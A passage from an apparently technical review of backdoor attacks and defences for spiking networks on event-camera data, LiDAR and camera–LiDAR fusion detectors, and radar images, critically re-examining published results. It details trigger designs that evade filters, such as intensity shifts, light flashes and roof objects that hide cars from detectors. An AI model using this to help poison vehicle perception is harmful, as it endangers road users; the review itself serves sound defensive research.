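The spectral signatures defence, which removes the samples that stand out most from their class, made almost no difference. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before filtering and after retraining on the remaining samples. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

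| Dataset | Static, before | Static, after | Moving, before | Moving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DVS128-Gesture | 99.3% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| N-Caltech101 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.3% |

The amount of poisoned data could explain this result even if the sensor had no effect. Abad and colleagues say only that they chose attack settings with a high ASR and high clean accuracy. If that meant poisoning 10% of the data, their highest rate, CIFAR10-DVS had about 900 poisoned recordings in the target class and about as many clean ones. At that share, spectral signatures did barely better than guessing even in Tamang's tests on photographs. In N-Caltech101, which has 101 classes, the poisoned recordings would outnumber the clean recordings of an average class by ten to one. Abad and colleagues also set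 the filter's cut-off at the 85th percentile, which removes at most 15% of a class, so most of the poisoned recordings would have remained even if the filter had ranked every sample perfectly.

### Which neurons did the pruning remove?

Fine-Pruning gave the most encouraging results. Abad and colleagues pruned between 10% and 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, with and without fine-tuning on clean recordings. Pruning alone drastically lowered clean accuracy in some settings and left the attack success rate (ASR) high. Fine-tuning alone often reduced the ASR about as much as the two together, and clean accuracy stayed high. They concluded that fine-tuning could be effective but might fail against moving triggers.

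The conclusion about pruning depends on which neurons Abad and colleagues removed. The original method starts with the neurons *least* active on clean images, but when discussing adaptive attackers, they write that the defence works by "pruning the neurons with the highest activation".

If they ranked the neurons with clean recordings and removed the most active ones, they deleted the neurons that recognise gestures and digits and kept the idle ones where a backdoor might be. Clean accuracy would collapse and the backdoor would survive, which is the pattern they report. In that case, the experiment doesn't show whether Fine-Pruning works on spiking networks. The code may instead use the right order and only the description may be wrong, since in their main account of the defence they write only that it ranks neurons by activation. Until someone checks, the failure of pruning in this paper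 is weak evidence against the defence. The result for fine-tuning alone is unaffected, because it involved no pruning.

Their adaptive attacks raise the same doubt, but one of them doesn't depend on the order. They trained networks in which the last convolutional layer stayed fixed while the rest learned the backdoor, so the defender pruned the wrong layer. On DVS128-Gesture, the attack success rate was 79% before Fine-Pruning and 89% after it. On CIFAR10-DVS it was 100% both times. Other attacks that poisoned only 0.1% or 1% of the data also survived in most cases. In DVS128-Gesture, 0.1% of the training set is about one recording. It is remarkable that so little would be enough to implant a backdoor, and this result in particular needs replicating.

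### Flashes of light

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce these triggers in front of a real event camera in *Flashy Backdoor*, which shares three authors with *Sneaky Spikes*. The static square cannot be reproduced directly, because a pattern that appears in the scene causes events only until the new brightness becomes the pixels' reference. The pattern then disappears from the data. To stay visible with the same polarity, it would have to steadily brighten or steadily darken.

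The trigger was a flashing light, with pauses that let the pixels readjust. The researchers trained networks on DVS128-Gesture recordings with simulated full-frame flashes and no real ones. They then recorded four people making the gestures, with 89 recordings without flashes and 78 in which a torch or a laser pointer flashed at the camera.

A clean network assigned 9.0% of the recordings with real flashes to the target class, about what guessing among 11 gestures would give, so the light alone did not cause the network to choose that class. The flashes did lower its accuracy from 76.4% to 61.5%. For the backdoored networks, the attack success rate depended heavily on how well the simulated flash matched the real one, ranging from 32.0% to 97.9% across all nine versions. The best match, which lasted three frames and had both brighter and darker events, gave the highest rate and a clean accuracy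 of 71.5%.

This demonstration is better than most physical tests in the field because the camera, the people and the trigger all differed from those in the training data. But the torch was only 20 centimetres from the sensor, and its beam spread out too much to work at greater distances. The laser pointer worked from further away. Anyone standing near the camera could see either light. A full-frame flash also causes a burst of events across the whole sensor, so Riaño and colleagues propose counting the events in each frame as one way to detect it. Outdoors, such a counter would probably have to tolerate headlights and reflections.

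The defences were tested on the simulated triggers. The squares in the table cover 30% of the frame and appear in all 16 frames, while the flashes fill the frame and last for six frames. Pruning removed 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and fine-tuning ran for a tenth as long as the original training.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, pruning | Clean accuracy, pruning | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, Fine-Pruning |
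|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture, square | 99.1% | 9.4% | 24.3% | 69.0% | 17.7% |
| DVS128-Gesture, flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| N-MNIST, square | 100% | 99.4% | 88.6% | 99.9% | 33.0% |
| N-MNIST, flash | 100% | 69.8% | 89.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, square | 95.8% | 70.8% | 33.3% | 85.3% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, flash | 95.9% | 99.9% | 11.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

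In the last row, the pruned network had a clean accuracy of 11.1% and assigned 99.9% of triggered recordings to the target class. It had probably stopped recognising anything and was assigning almost every input to that class. Fine-Pruning kept clean accuracy within five percentage points of its original level in all six rows.

These results conflict with those in *Sneaky Spikes* on the value of pruning. In four of the six rows, pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the ASR far more than fine-tuning alone. Riaño and colleagues write that pruning removes the less influential neurons first, which is close to the order in the original Fine-Pruning method, so this may be the fairer test of it. But the triggers were larger and the fine-tuning lasted only two to four passes through the data, so the comparison is not clean. Even in this order, pruning 80% of the layer ruined clean accuracy on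 DVS128-Gesture. On photographs, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg could remove a similar share of channels with little loss of accuracy, and their defender would have stopped pruning once clean accuracy fell too far.

### Ten models for every condition

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained 90 backdoored models, ten for each combination of three datasets and three triggers (static, moving and dynamic), mostly with a different target class each time. They also trained 30 clean models, ten per dataset. The attack success rate was 100%. The table adds up the published results for the three datasets.

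| Detector | Clean models passed (of 30) | Static found (of 30) | Moving found (of 30) | Dynamic found (of 30) | Right target named (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| ABS | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MM-BD | 28 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| TMPBD | 26 | 29 | 29 | 30 | 86 |

TMPBD is Li and colleagues' own method. Neural Cleanse is less useful than it first appears, because its answers depended on the dataset and not on the attack. According to Li and colleagues, it found no backdoor in any DVS128-Gesture model, and it reported class 2 as the target for every CIFAR10-DVS model and class 89 for every N-Caltech101 model, including the clean ones. It named the correct target in two cases, both of which were cases where the attacker had happened to choose class 2. One published figure, a 0% detection rate for moving triggers on CIFAR10-DVS, doesn't fit this description,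 because a method that always answers "class 2" would score 100% there.

In Li and colleagues' tests, ABS judged every model to be clean, whereas Abad and colleagues had found that it flagged clean models. The two teams had adapted it differently. Li and colleagues could not sweep a neuron through intermediate values, so they searched for inputs that made each neuron in the last layer fire as often as possible. This search found suspicious neurons, but every attempt to reconstruct a trigger from them failed. The opposite errors are better evidence about the two adaptations than about the original method.

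MM-BD looks for a class whose score can be pushed unusually far above the others. Spiking networks have no raw scores to compare, so Li and colleagues used firing rates instead. The method rarely gave false alarms. On DVS128-Gesture, it detected 80% of the moving triggers, 10% of the dynamic ones and none of the static ones. When it did detect a backdoor, it usually identified the wrong class.

### Reading the membrane potential

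A neuron's firing rate does not show how close the neuron came to firing. With a threshold of 1, membrane potentials of 0.95 and 0.05 both produce an output of 0. Li and colleagues compared a clean and a backdoored model on clean gestures. The firing rates hardly differed, but in the backdoored model the target class had a clearly higher membrane potential than the other classes.

Their detector, temporal membrane potential backdoor detection (TMPBD), therefore keeps MM-BD's test and replaces the firing rate with the average membrane potential over time:

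$$r_c = \max_{x}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t}\hat V_{c,t}(x) \;-\; \max_{k\ne c}\frac1T\sum_{t}\hat V_{k,t}(x)\right]$$

Here V̂ is the potential of the output neurons for a class, averaged if the class has several. As in MM-BD, the defender then asks how likely the largest of the K classes' leads, r_max, would be by chance. Li and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, to the other leads. If G is the fitted cumulative distribution, then

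$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^K$$

If p is below 0.05, the defender reports a backdoor with that class as its target.

With 11 classes, a lead that exceeds 99% of the fitted distribution gives p = 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 0.10, so the defender accepts the model. A lead that exceeds 99.9% gives p ≈ 0.01, so the defender rejects the model.

TMPBD found 88 of the 90 backdoors and named the right class for 86, but it also raised false alarms. Of the ten clean models for each dataset, it wrongly flagged one for DVS128-Gesture, one for N-Caltech101 and two for CIFAR10-DVS. A second set of results in the same paper shows two for DVS128-Gesture. With so few clean models, the true rates could be considerably higher or lower. On CIFAR10-DVS, lowering the limit for p from 0.05 to 0.02 halved the false alarms without missing any backdoors, but choosing the limit this way requires testing models already known to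 be clean or backdoored.

Li and colleagues left N-MNIST out of the main comparison. Its digits differ in so few pixels that a clean model behaves as if it had a backdoor, and TMPBD in its normal form cannot distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. With settings tuned to N-MNIST, TMPBD's accuracy reached 97%.

Li and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers who trained the network to keep the target class's potential low. Both could evade detection, but their models performed worse. In the first attack, clean accuracy fell by about 17% and the attack success rate by 96%, which left almost no backdoor. In the second, clean accuracy fell by 27% and the attack success rate by 29%. Li and colleagues call both attacks practically useless. That is fair for the first, but the second backdoor still works about 70% of the time, which would be a concern in a car, although the poor clean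 accuracy would probably stop anyone from using the model. The tests covered only static triggers on one dataset, and Li and colleagues note that attacks which spread the effect out or exploit the timing of spikes remain unexplored.

### Limiting the input to each neuron

The team's repair method is neural dendrites suppression backdoor mitigation (NDSBM). A similar repair for ordinary networks limits how large a neuron's activation can become. Spikes are already limited to 0 and 1, so NDSBM limits the input instead. In each convolution block, it cuts off the value X that reaches certain neurons at a floor F and a ceiling C:

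$$X_t' = \max\big(F,\;\min(C,\,X_t)\big)$$

The defender starts with limits too wide to have any effect, then narrows them while trying to keep the output potentials on clean recordings unchanged. This requires some clean recordings but no labels. The limit applies to the combined effect of all the neurons that fired, because X is the sum of their signals, although Li and colleagues describe the method as limiting the weights of individual connections.

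Narrow limits also reduce accuracy on clean inputs. To avoid this, a defender can first use TMPBD to identify the target class, then send an input to the repaired model only if the original model assigned it to that class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on DVS128-Gesture, the only dataset used to test the repair, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning with labels | NDSBM | NDSBM with TMPBD |
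|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 100% (98.1%) | 4.4% (56.3%) | 30.4% (72.2%) | 19.9% (96.3%) |
| Moving | 100% (97.2%) | 5.9% (70.3%) | 29.9% (83.4%) | 38.1% (95.9%) |
| Dynamic | 100% (84.7%) | 3.3% (88.5%) | 8.4% (89.9%) | 2.8% (92.1%) |

The paper's abstract gives the results for the dynamic trigger, whose attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.44%, or to 2.81% with detection. The much cruder static and moving squares remained effective far more often. Their results also varied greatly between models, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for the moving trigger under the combined method.

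The drop in ASR from 8.44% to 2.81% is puzzling. When the original ASR is 100%, the original model assigns every triggered input to the target class. If the defender has identified that class correctly, as TMPBD did for all these models, every triggered input goes to the repaired model, so the ASR should be the same as for NDSBM alone. Detection can then protect clean accuracy but not lower the ASR. The two columns probably come from repairs with different settings, or differ by chance. Chance could play a large part, because the repair used 20 recordings from each of the test set's 11 classes, leaving only 68 for measuring the results.

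NDSBM also lowered the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor, from 97.7% to 72.5%. Most of the accuracy lost to NDSBM is therefore caused by the repair itself, as Xu, Xu and Zhu also found in photographs, using never-poisoned twin models. Fine-tuning lowered the clean models' accuracy even more, to 64.6%, perhaps because it made 50 passes through only 220 recordings. But it removed all three kinds of backdoor more thoroughly than NDSBM. When Riaño and colleagues fine-tuned for only four passes on the same dataset, the ASR for their square was still 69.0%.

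### The data or the network?

When a defence fails here, the cause could be either the event data or the spiking network. The comparison between MM-BD and TMPBD comes closest to separating the two. Li and colleagues ran both defences on the same models, trained on the same data, with the same kind of search. Replacing firing rates with membrane potentials raised the number of backdoors found from 26 to 88 out of 90. Since the event data did not change, MM-BD must have failed because of how it read the network's output.

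The results for Neural Cleanse are harder to explain. Li and colleagues suspect that its search space is too large. A recording with 16 frames of 128×128 pixels and two polarities has 524,288 values, about 170 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph. But Neural Cleanse has worked on photographs much larger than CIFAR-10's, so size alone is not a convincing explanation. The rough gradients of a spiking network could be just as important.

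In *Event Trojan*, Wang and colleagues attacked 22 conventional networks, such as ResNets and vision transformers, which process event data without spiking neurons. A separate step converts the events into something like an image before the network receives them. The attacker cannot access that converted image and has to add events to the stream before the conversion.

The immutable trigger adds 100 events with the same positions, times and polarity to every recording. The mutable trigger keeps the positions, but a small network chooses the times to suit each recording. Both triggers add complete events, so rounding would not remove them. On N-Caltech101, the immutable trigger had an attack success rate of 96.7% on a ResNet-18 but only 14.7% to 21.6% on three other networks. The mutable trigger reached 87.7% to 99.9% on the same four networks. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with no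 control over training, but the mutable trigger needs a stronger one, because they trained its generator together with the victim's classifier.

The paper tests one defence, Neural Polarizer, which inserts an extra layer to filter out trigger features. It doesn't name the network used for this test. The results that follow, before and after the defence, assume it was the ResNet-18 used in several of the other checks.

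| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable, in the event stream | 96.7% | 22.0% | 85.6% | 66.8% |
| Mutable, in the event stream | 99.7% | 64.1% | 86.2% | 83.0% |
| BadNets patch, in the converted image | 0% | 1.0% | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Frequency trigger, in the converted image | 43.4% | 0% | 82.5% | 15.6% |

A defence can evidently perform poorly on event data even when the network has no spiking neurons. Wang and colleagues argue that triggers in the stream are harder to filter out than triggers in the converted image, because their features are more closely mixed with those of the real events, but the last two rows don't support this. On a ResNet-18, the patch had failed even before the defence, and the network was wrong about five times in six after the defence was applied against the frequency trigger. Neural Polarizer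 did reduce the ASR of both event triggers, although clean accuracy fell by nearly 19 points with the immutable one.

This test includes none of the defences from the spiking experiments, and none of these four papers tests Neural Polarizer on a spiking network. Separating the two causes would require training a spiking and a conventional network on the same poisoned recordings and applying the same defence to both. Some developers already produce such pairs, because one way to build a spiking network is to train a conventional one and convert it. Riaño and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues in which more than 99% of the backdoor's effect survived the conversion. A buyer who could obtain the conventional version might do best to inspect it, because it has the continuous values that ABS and MM-BD need.

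## LiDAR, camera–LiDAR fusion and radar images, 2022–2026

A LiDAR produces neither a picture nor a stream of events but a list of points, called a point cloud. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, write each point as

$$v_i = (p_i,\; f_i), \qquad p_i = (x_i,\, y_i,\, z_i)$$

where p is the position and f stands for any additional features. On a vehicle's LiDAR, f is usually the intensity of the returning light, which depends on the material and the angle of the surface. In computer-made shapes, f can be the direction in which the surface faces.

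The points in a LiDAR scan have no natural order, their number changes from scan to scan, and they thin out with distance. A car 10 metres away returns about 16 times as many points as the same car at 40 metres, because it fills 16 times as much of the field of view. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways networks handle such data. They can project the points onto a flat grid, divide space into small boxes called voxels, or process the points directly. A defence written for pixels therefore has no single equivalent for LiDAR.

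### Many boxes instead of one label

An image classifier gives each picture one label, while a LiDAR object detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, size and orientation. The attacker usually wants a car's box to vanish or shrink, so there is no target class.

Attacks that make a detector miss an object break the assumptions behind several image defences. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class, but there is no such class if the attacker wants the model to report nothing. STRIP measures how uncertain the model is about its single prediction for an image, whereas a detector may make a dozen predictions for a street scene and none for the car that has vanished. Spectral signatures and activation clustering first group the training data by label. If the attacker deletes a car's box from the training data, that car has no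 label and is left out of every group.

The attack success rate (ASR) also has a different meaning here. Zhang and colleagues define it as the share of target vehicles that the backdoored model misses when the trigger is present. All detectors miss some vehicles, so even a model without a backdoor has a nonzero ASR, which has to be measured.

### Cleaning a point cloud

Developers routinely process point clouds before training, either to remove errors or to add variety. Some of these steps also destroy triggers. The most important is statistical outlier removal, which deletes stray points. It computes the average distance dᵢ from each point to its k nearest neighbours and deletes the point if

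$$d_i > \mu + \delta\,\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those distances over the whole cloud. Ning and colleagues used k = 30 and δ = 2. If the mean is 10 centimetres and the standard deviation 3, the step deletes every point whose neighbours are more than 16 centimetres away on average.

The other common steps are random. Dropout deletes some points (up to half in Ning and colleagues' settings), jitter moves each point slightly, and others rotate, rescale or shift the whole cloud.

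Ning and colleagues tested these steps on single objects. Outlier removal would be harder to use on a whole street scene, because the points on distant objects are widely spaced. A single cut-off for the scene would delete parts of a distant pedestrian before it removed any of a dense cluster of points on a nearby car.

### An object on the roof

Zhang and colleagues were the first to study backdoors in LiDAR object detection. Their attacker supplies some of the training data and knows the design of the victim's model, but doesn't control the training. Their trigger adds points to the scan because it is easier to add an object to a scene than to make a real car reflect fewer pulses. In the poisoned frames, vehicles had an extra cluster of points on the roof and no bounding box, so the model learned to ignore vehicles that carry such an object.

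The training data were 3,187 clean frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, plus poisoned frames that made up 14% of the total. On the PIXOR detector, the ASR was 92% for a sphere of radius 0.4 metres and 71% for one of radius 0.2 metres. The share of vehicles that PIXOR detected in clean frames fell by 7 percentage points with the larger sphere and 2 with the smaller. The ASR was 83% on PointPillars and 63% on VoxelNet, two other detectors.

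A person checking the data could notice cars without boxes. In a second version of the attack, the trigger was attached to fake vehicles, clusters of points that resemble a vehicle to the network but not to people. This version had an ASR of 75% on PIXOR. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 people to mark all the vehicles in a set of frames, and only 13.5% of the responses recognised the fakes. The survey shows that the clusters do not look like cars to people, as intended. Because the participants were looking for vehicles, it provides little evidence about whether an inspector looking for tampering would find the clusters odd.

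In a physical test, a car with a LiDAR drove towards a parked car that had a real object on its roof. The triggers in the models' training data had all been simulated.

| Object on the roof | Frames | ASR, boxes deleted | ASR, fake vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Cardboard box, model trained for the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase, model trained for the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |

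The values in the first two rows are higher than the KITTI results, which is unusual for a physical test. This is probably because the car was never more than 30 metres away, so both it and the trigger returned many points. The frames also come from a few approaches to one car, so they are far from independent.

More seriously, Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a clean model misses a car with the same objects on its roof. They cite earlier work in which a specially shaped object on the roof hid a car from an ordinary detector. A bag or a ball is probably much less effective, but without a clean-model comparison it is unclear how much of the 96% is due to the backdoor.

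They tested one defence, which was to add training frames in which vehicles carried various objects on their roofs and kept their bounding boxes. Adding one such frame for each poisoned frame cut the ASR for the cargo bag from 94% to 77%, or to 72% when the added objects were all box-shaped, like the bag. Zhang and colleagues point out that these rates are still very high and that a defender wouldn't know which shape to add. However, a defender could add many more of these frames, which might lower the ASR further. VoxelNet's lower ASR is further evidence that varied training data might help, since Zhang and colleagues suggest that the random variation in its normal training may have protected it.

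They also proposed combining the LiDAR with a camera or radar, which might still detect the car. They did not test this and expected that an attacker could respond with a trigger for both sensors.

### A trigger that enters through the camera

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a trigger in the camera images alone can be enough to backdoor a camera–LiDAR fusion model. The attacker poisons the images and their labels but not the LiDAR data.

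The systems attacked in *BadFusion* combine LiDAR and camera data in three steps. They project the LiDAR points onto the camera image, extract visual features from the image with a network, and attach to each LiDAR point the features found at its position. Parts of the image where no LiDAR point falls contribute little or nothing. According to the paper's extended version, usually only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15×15 trigger coincided with a LiDAR point. The positions of these pixels within the trigger changed from frame to frame.

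Fusion can therefore work as an accidental defence. A detailed pattern reaches the detector as a few scattered samples that differ every time, which makes the pattern hard to learn. Chaturvedi and colleagues used a single-colour patch, placed where many LiDAR points fall on the car, so that any sample of it looks much the same. The table compares this patch with three older camera triggers on KITTI, with 15% of the training data poisoned to make the model draw too small a box around a car.

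| Fusion model | OptimizedTrigger | BadDet | UntarOD | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 49.5% | 39.3% | 46.7% | 95.3% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5.5% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 90.5% |
| EPNet | 95.5% | 5.9% | 92.0% | 92.4% |

The paper's text gives 94.3% for BadFusion on EPNet, but its results table lists that figure for a version in which the attacker can also read the LiDAR data during the attack.

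The first row overstates how well the older attacks worked on MVX-Net, because the three poisoned models had learned to draw small boxes whether or not the trigger was present. Detection quality is usually measured by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that reflects how many objects a model finds and how well its boxes fit. On clean data, the poisoned models scored between 18.9 and 65.0, compared with 93.8 for a clean model, so any ordinary test would have exposed them.

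EPNet lacks most of this accidental protection. It computes the visual features for each LiDAR point by interpolating between neighbouring positions in the image, so parts of the trigger that no point hits can still affect those features. One of the older triggers even did slightly better than BadFusion on EPNet. A small design choice in the fusion step changed the ASR of the same trigger from about 5% to 95%. This is useful when choosing a system, although BadFusion worked on all three.

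Chaturvedi and colleagues tried three defences, only on MVX-Net.

| Defence | ASR | mAP on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 88.7 |
| Noise added to the camera image | 94.9% | 89.3 |
| JPEG compression at 60% quality | 95.0% | 90.0 |
| Strong regularisation, then fine-tuning | 93.1% | 87.2 |

None of these methods detects anything, although the paper introduces them as backdoor detection methods. The first two come from research on adversarial examples and were poorly suited to this trigger. The noise changed each pixel by at most 10 levels out of 255, which hardly alters the average colour of a plain patch. JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, and a plain patch has almost none.

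The third is a better test. It uses a strong penalty on large weights to push the weights far from their original values, then restores the accuracy by fine-tuning. This resembles the repairs that worked on some photograph models, but it failed here. However, it was tried with only one setting on one network, and the clean score stayed within two points of its starting value, so a harsher version might have removed more of the backdoor.

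Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the attack as a sticker on a real vehicle, but they pasted all the triggers into KITTI images and did not photograph a real sticker. They acknowledge that the attack can fail when too few LiDAR points fall on the car, and that it can affect the wrong car when two overlap in the image.

### Triggers outside the coordinates

The cleaning steps all change the positions of the points or delete some of them. Ning and colleagues noticed that none of them changes the intensity. Their attack, SRBA, leaves every position as it was and adds the same small shift to the additional features of some of the points:

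$$(p_i,\; f_i)\;\rightarrow\;(p_i,\; f_i + s)$$

The object keeps its exact shape, so someone looking at the points would see nothing wrong unless the viewing software also displayed the intensity.

The task is to classify single objects, including some cut out of KITTI scenes. Each sample therefore has one label, which suits the image defences better. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 94.4% and 100% on six networks and three datasets.

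Ning and colleagues then added the cleaning steps one after another while training the PointNet network on the KITTI objects. They compared their attack with four older ones: PointBA-I, which adds a small ball of points; PointBA-O, which rotates the object; and IRBA and MirrorAttack, which deform it. The figures are ASRs, except in the last column.

| Cleaning during training | PointBA-I | PointBA-O | IRBA | MirrorAttack | SRBA | Clean accuracy, SRBA |
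|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 62.8% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 98.7% | 86.5% |
| Outlier removal | 0.0% | 61.7% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 99.2% | 86.2% |
| + rotation up to 20° | 0.4% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 75.9% | 99.5% | 85.7% |
| + rotation in any direction | 4.3% | 1.3% | 50.3% | 11.1% | 99.8% | 80.1% |
| + scaling, shift, dropout and jitter | 4.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 99.6% | 80.4% |

These are some of the best results for a simple defence on any sensor. Outlier removal alone eliminated the ball-of-points trigger and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a slight rotation did the same for the rotated-object trigger. Neither defence required trusted data or knowledge of the trigger. Rotation in any direction reduced clean accuracy more, probably because the network could no longer rely on real cars and pedestrians being upright. SRBA survived every defence because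 none of them changed the part of the data that carried its trigger.

Ning and colleagues also tested two of the 2018–2019 filters. To apply STRIP, they superimposed one point cloud on another. STRIP detected the ball-of-points trigger but not SRBA, whose triggered samples had nearly the same entropies as clean ones. The added points apparently break up the shifted pattern of intensities.

The spectral-signature test is less convincing. Ning and colleagues scored 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples, and the two groups overlapped. The poisoned samples were a clear minority, as the method requires, but Ning and colleagues drew the samples at random from each dataset, apparently without separating them by class as the original method does. In a mixture of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the differences between classes would probably hide the trigger. They also published only the score distributions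 and did not remove the suspicious samples and retrain.

### Noise in the intensity

Ning and colleagues' last defence, aimed at SRBA itself, added random noise to the additional features of every training sample. When SRBA shifted between 200 and 800 points per cloud, the ASR after this defence was 83% to 84% on the KITTI objects and 73% to 82% on ModelNet10, a set of computer-made shapes. When it shifted 1,024 points, the ASR fell to 32.9% on KITTI and 39.3% on ModelNet10. Accuracy on clean samples hardly changed in either case.

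The paper calls the defence ineffective, but it cuts the ASR to a third of its original value with almost no downside, which is better than most repairs achieve. The pattern also has a plausible explanation. If the 1,024 points make up the whole cloud and the noise shifts all the intensities in a sample together, clean samples with noise look just like triggered ones, so the network can't associate the shift with one class. If the trigger affects only some of the points, those points still differ from the rest. Independent noise on each point might reduce that difference, but it could also hide useful information.

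A more direct defence is to train without the additional features. A model that never receives the intensity can't respond to a trigger in it. The loss in accuracy would depend on the task, since intensity helps to separate materials that have similar shapes. For computer-made shapes, a defender can lose less accuracy by recomputing the direction of each surface from the positions of its points and discarding the values that came with the data.

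SRBA has been carried out only on data files. To get the same effect on a road, an attacker would have to change how a real surface reflects laser light.

### How a surface reflects

*MOBA*, from largely the same team as BadFusion, starts from the observation that simulated triggers often fail on real LiDARs because the simulation ignores the trigger's material. A mirror-like surface sends a strong echo only when the pulse hits it almost head-on, while a rough, pale surface scatters light in all directions and so gives a weaker but more dependable echo. MOBA uses standard optical models to pick a material whose echo changes little with the viewing angle, and to give the simulated trigger in the poisoned data a realistic intensity.

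In the preprint *MOBA*, the researchers trained models on KITTI with 15% of the data poisoned and tested them on about 500 new samples that they recorded on real roads with a real trigger on a car. It reports an attack success rate (ASR) for shrinking the bounding box of 90.2% to 94.0% on three LiDAR detectors and 95.9% on the fusion model MVX-Net. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 70% on one of the LiDAR detectors and 65% on MVX-Net.

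The evidence that the optical modelling made the difference is weaker than these figures suggest. On MVX-Net, the preprint compares four ways of setting the intensity in the simulated trigger:

| Intensity in the simulated trigger | ASR |
|---|---|
| Computed from the optical model | 95.91% |
| Random | 91.83% |
| None | 81.63% |
| Always 0.5 | 79.59% |

These percentages match 47, 45, 40 and 39 successes out of 49. If the test used 49 samples, the optical model beat random numbers by two samples. MOBA's material scores are also an unreliable guide to ASR. They correctly put the chosen coating first, but they rank aluminium above copper and paper, even though aluminium had the lowest ASR (37.3%, compared with 78.4% for copper and 46% to 51% for the paper versions).

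MOBA's lead over earlier attacks should also be read with caution. The preprint reports an ASR of 34% to 43% for Zhang and colleagues' attack, but that test used MOBA's small flat trigger. The original attack used much larger objects and reached 96% on the road. The comparison shows that a small trigger needs more careful preparation, not that the older attack fails outside a simulation.

The results on MVX-Net, a camera–LiDAR fusion model, bear on Zhang and colleagues' hope that a second sensor would detect the hidden car. MOBA altered only the LiDAR points in the poisoned training data and left the camera images clean, yet the model still learned the backdoor. When the goal was to make the car disappear, the ASR was 58.3% on MVX-Net, compared with 95.3% on the LiDAR-only VoxelNet, so the camera may have kept some boxes in place. But the mAP on triggered samples fell by 99.8%, which suggests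 that the remaining boxes were nearly useless. A system that runs a separate detector for each sensor and compares their outputs might do better than one that merges the data inside a single network, because disagreement between a poisoned LiDAR detector and a clean camera detector could serve as a warning.

The preprint reports no test of a backdoor defence. The training did include random transformations and random sampling of points, and the trigger still worked. A defender might look for patches that are unusually bright for their surroundings, but number plates and road signs are designed to reflect strongly and would set off many false alarms.

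### Failed, unsuitable or untried

A defence can be missing from the list of successes for very different reasons. The table sorts the main reasons, based on the papers on Zhang and colleagues' attack, BadFusion, SRBA and MOBA.

| Defence | Object detection | Classification of single objects |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal and rotation | Outlier removal not tried; some random transformations used in training | Stopped two of four older attacks almost completely; failed against SRBA |
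| Extra training data or noise in training | Reduced the ASR of the roof objects to 72–77% | Reduced the ASR of SRBA to 33–84% |
| Camera noise and JPEG compression | Failed against BadFusion | Not applicable, as there is no camera image |
| STRIP and spectral signatures | Unsuitable without a redesign | Failed against SRBA, though the spectral test was doubtful |
| Neural Cleanse | Unsuitable without a redesign | No result in the main experiments |
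| Pruning | Not tried | No result in the main experiments |
| Fine-tuning | Failed against BadFusion after strong regularisation | No result in the main experiments |

The most surprising gap in testing is pruning, which doesn't depend on the data format and so could be tried on LiDAR detectors. A defender could run Fine-Pruning by recording activations on clean frames and pruning until the mAP drops too far. Adversarial neuron pruning needs only a loss to increase, and it can use the detector's training loss.

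Other defences would run but produce meaningless results. Zhang and colleagues describe PIXOR's input as a grid in which each cell is 1 if it contains a point and 0 if it doesn't. SCALE-UP, which multiplies the input values, would therefore flag every scene as suspicious, as it would with event frames of zeros and ones. Multiplying the point coordinates instead would be a different test, because it would move every car further away and make it larger.

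### Speckle in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) looks closer to photography because its output is a grid of pixels. An aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses as it moves and combines the echoes from its whole path into one detailed image. Most image defences can run on these images without code changes, but the noise behaves differently from noise in photographs.

Each pixel adds up the echoes of many small reflectors on the ground. Depending on their exact distances, the waves reinforce or cancel one another, which gives even a uniform field a grainy texture called speckle. The usual model multiplies the true reflectivity R by a random factor n:

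$$I = R\,n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[n] = 1, \qquad \operatorname{sd}(n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}$$

L is the number of independent images, or looks, that the system averages. In this model the noise grows with the brightness of the scene.

Suppose L is 4 and a trigger adds 10 units of brightness to each pixel in a 25-pixel square. In a dark area with a reflectivity of 20, such as water, the speckle in one pixel has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging over 25 independent pixels reduces this to 2, so the trigger stands out by five standard deviations. In a bright area with a reflectivity of 200, such as a city, the averaged speckle has a standard deviation of 20, so the same trigger amounts to half a standard deviation and can be lost in the noise.

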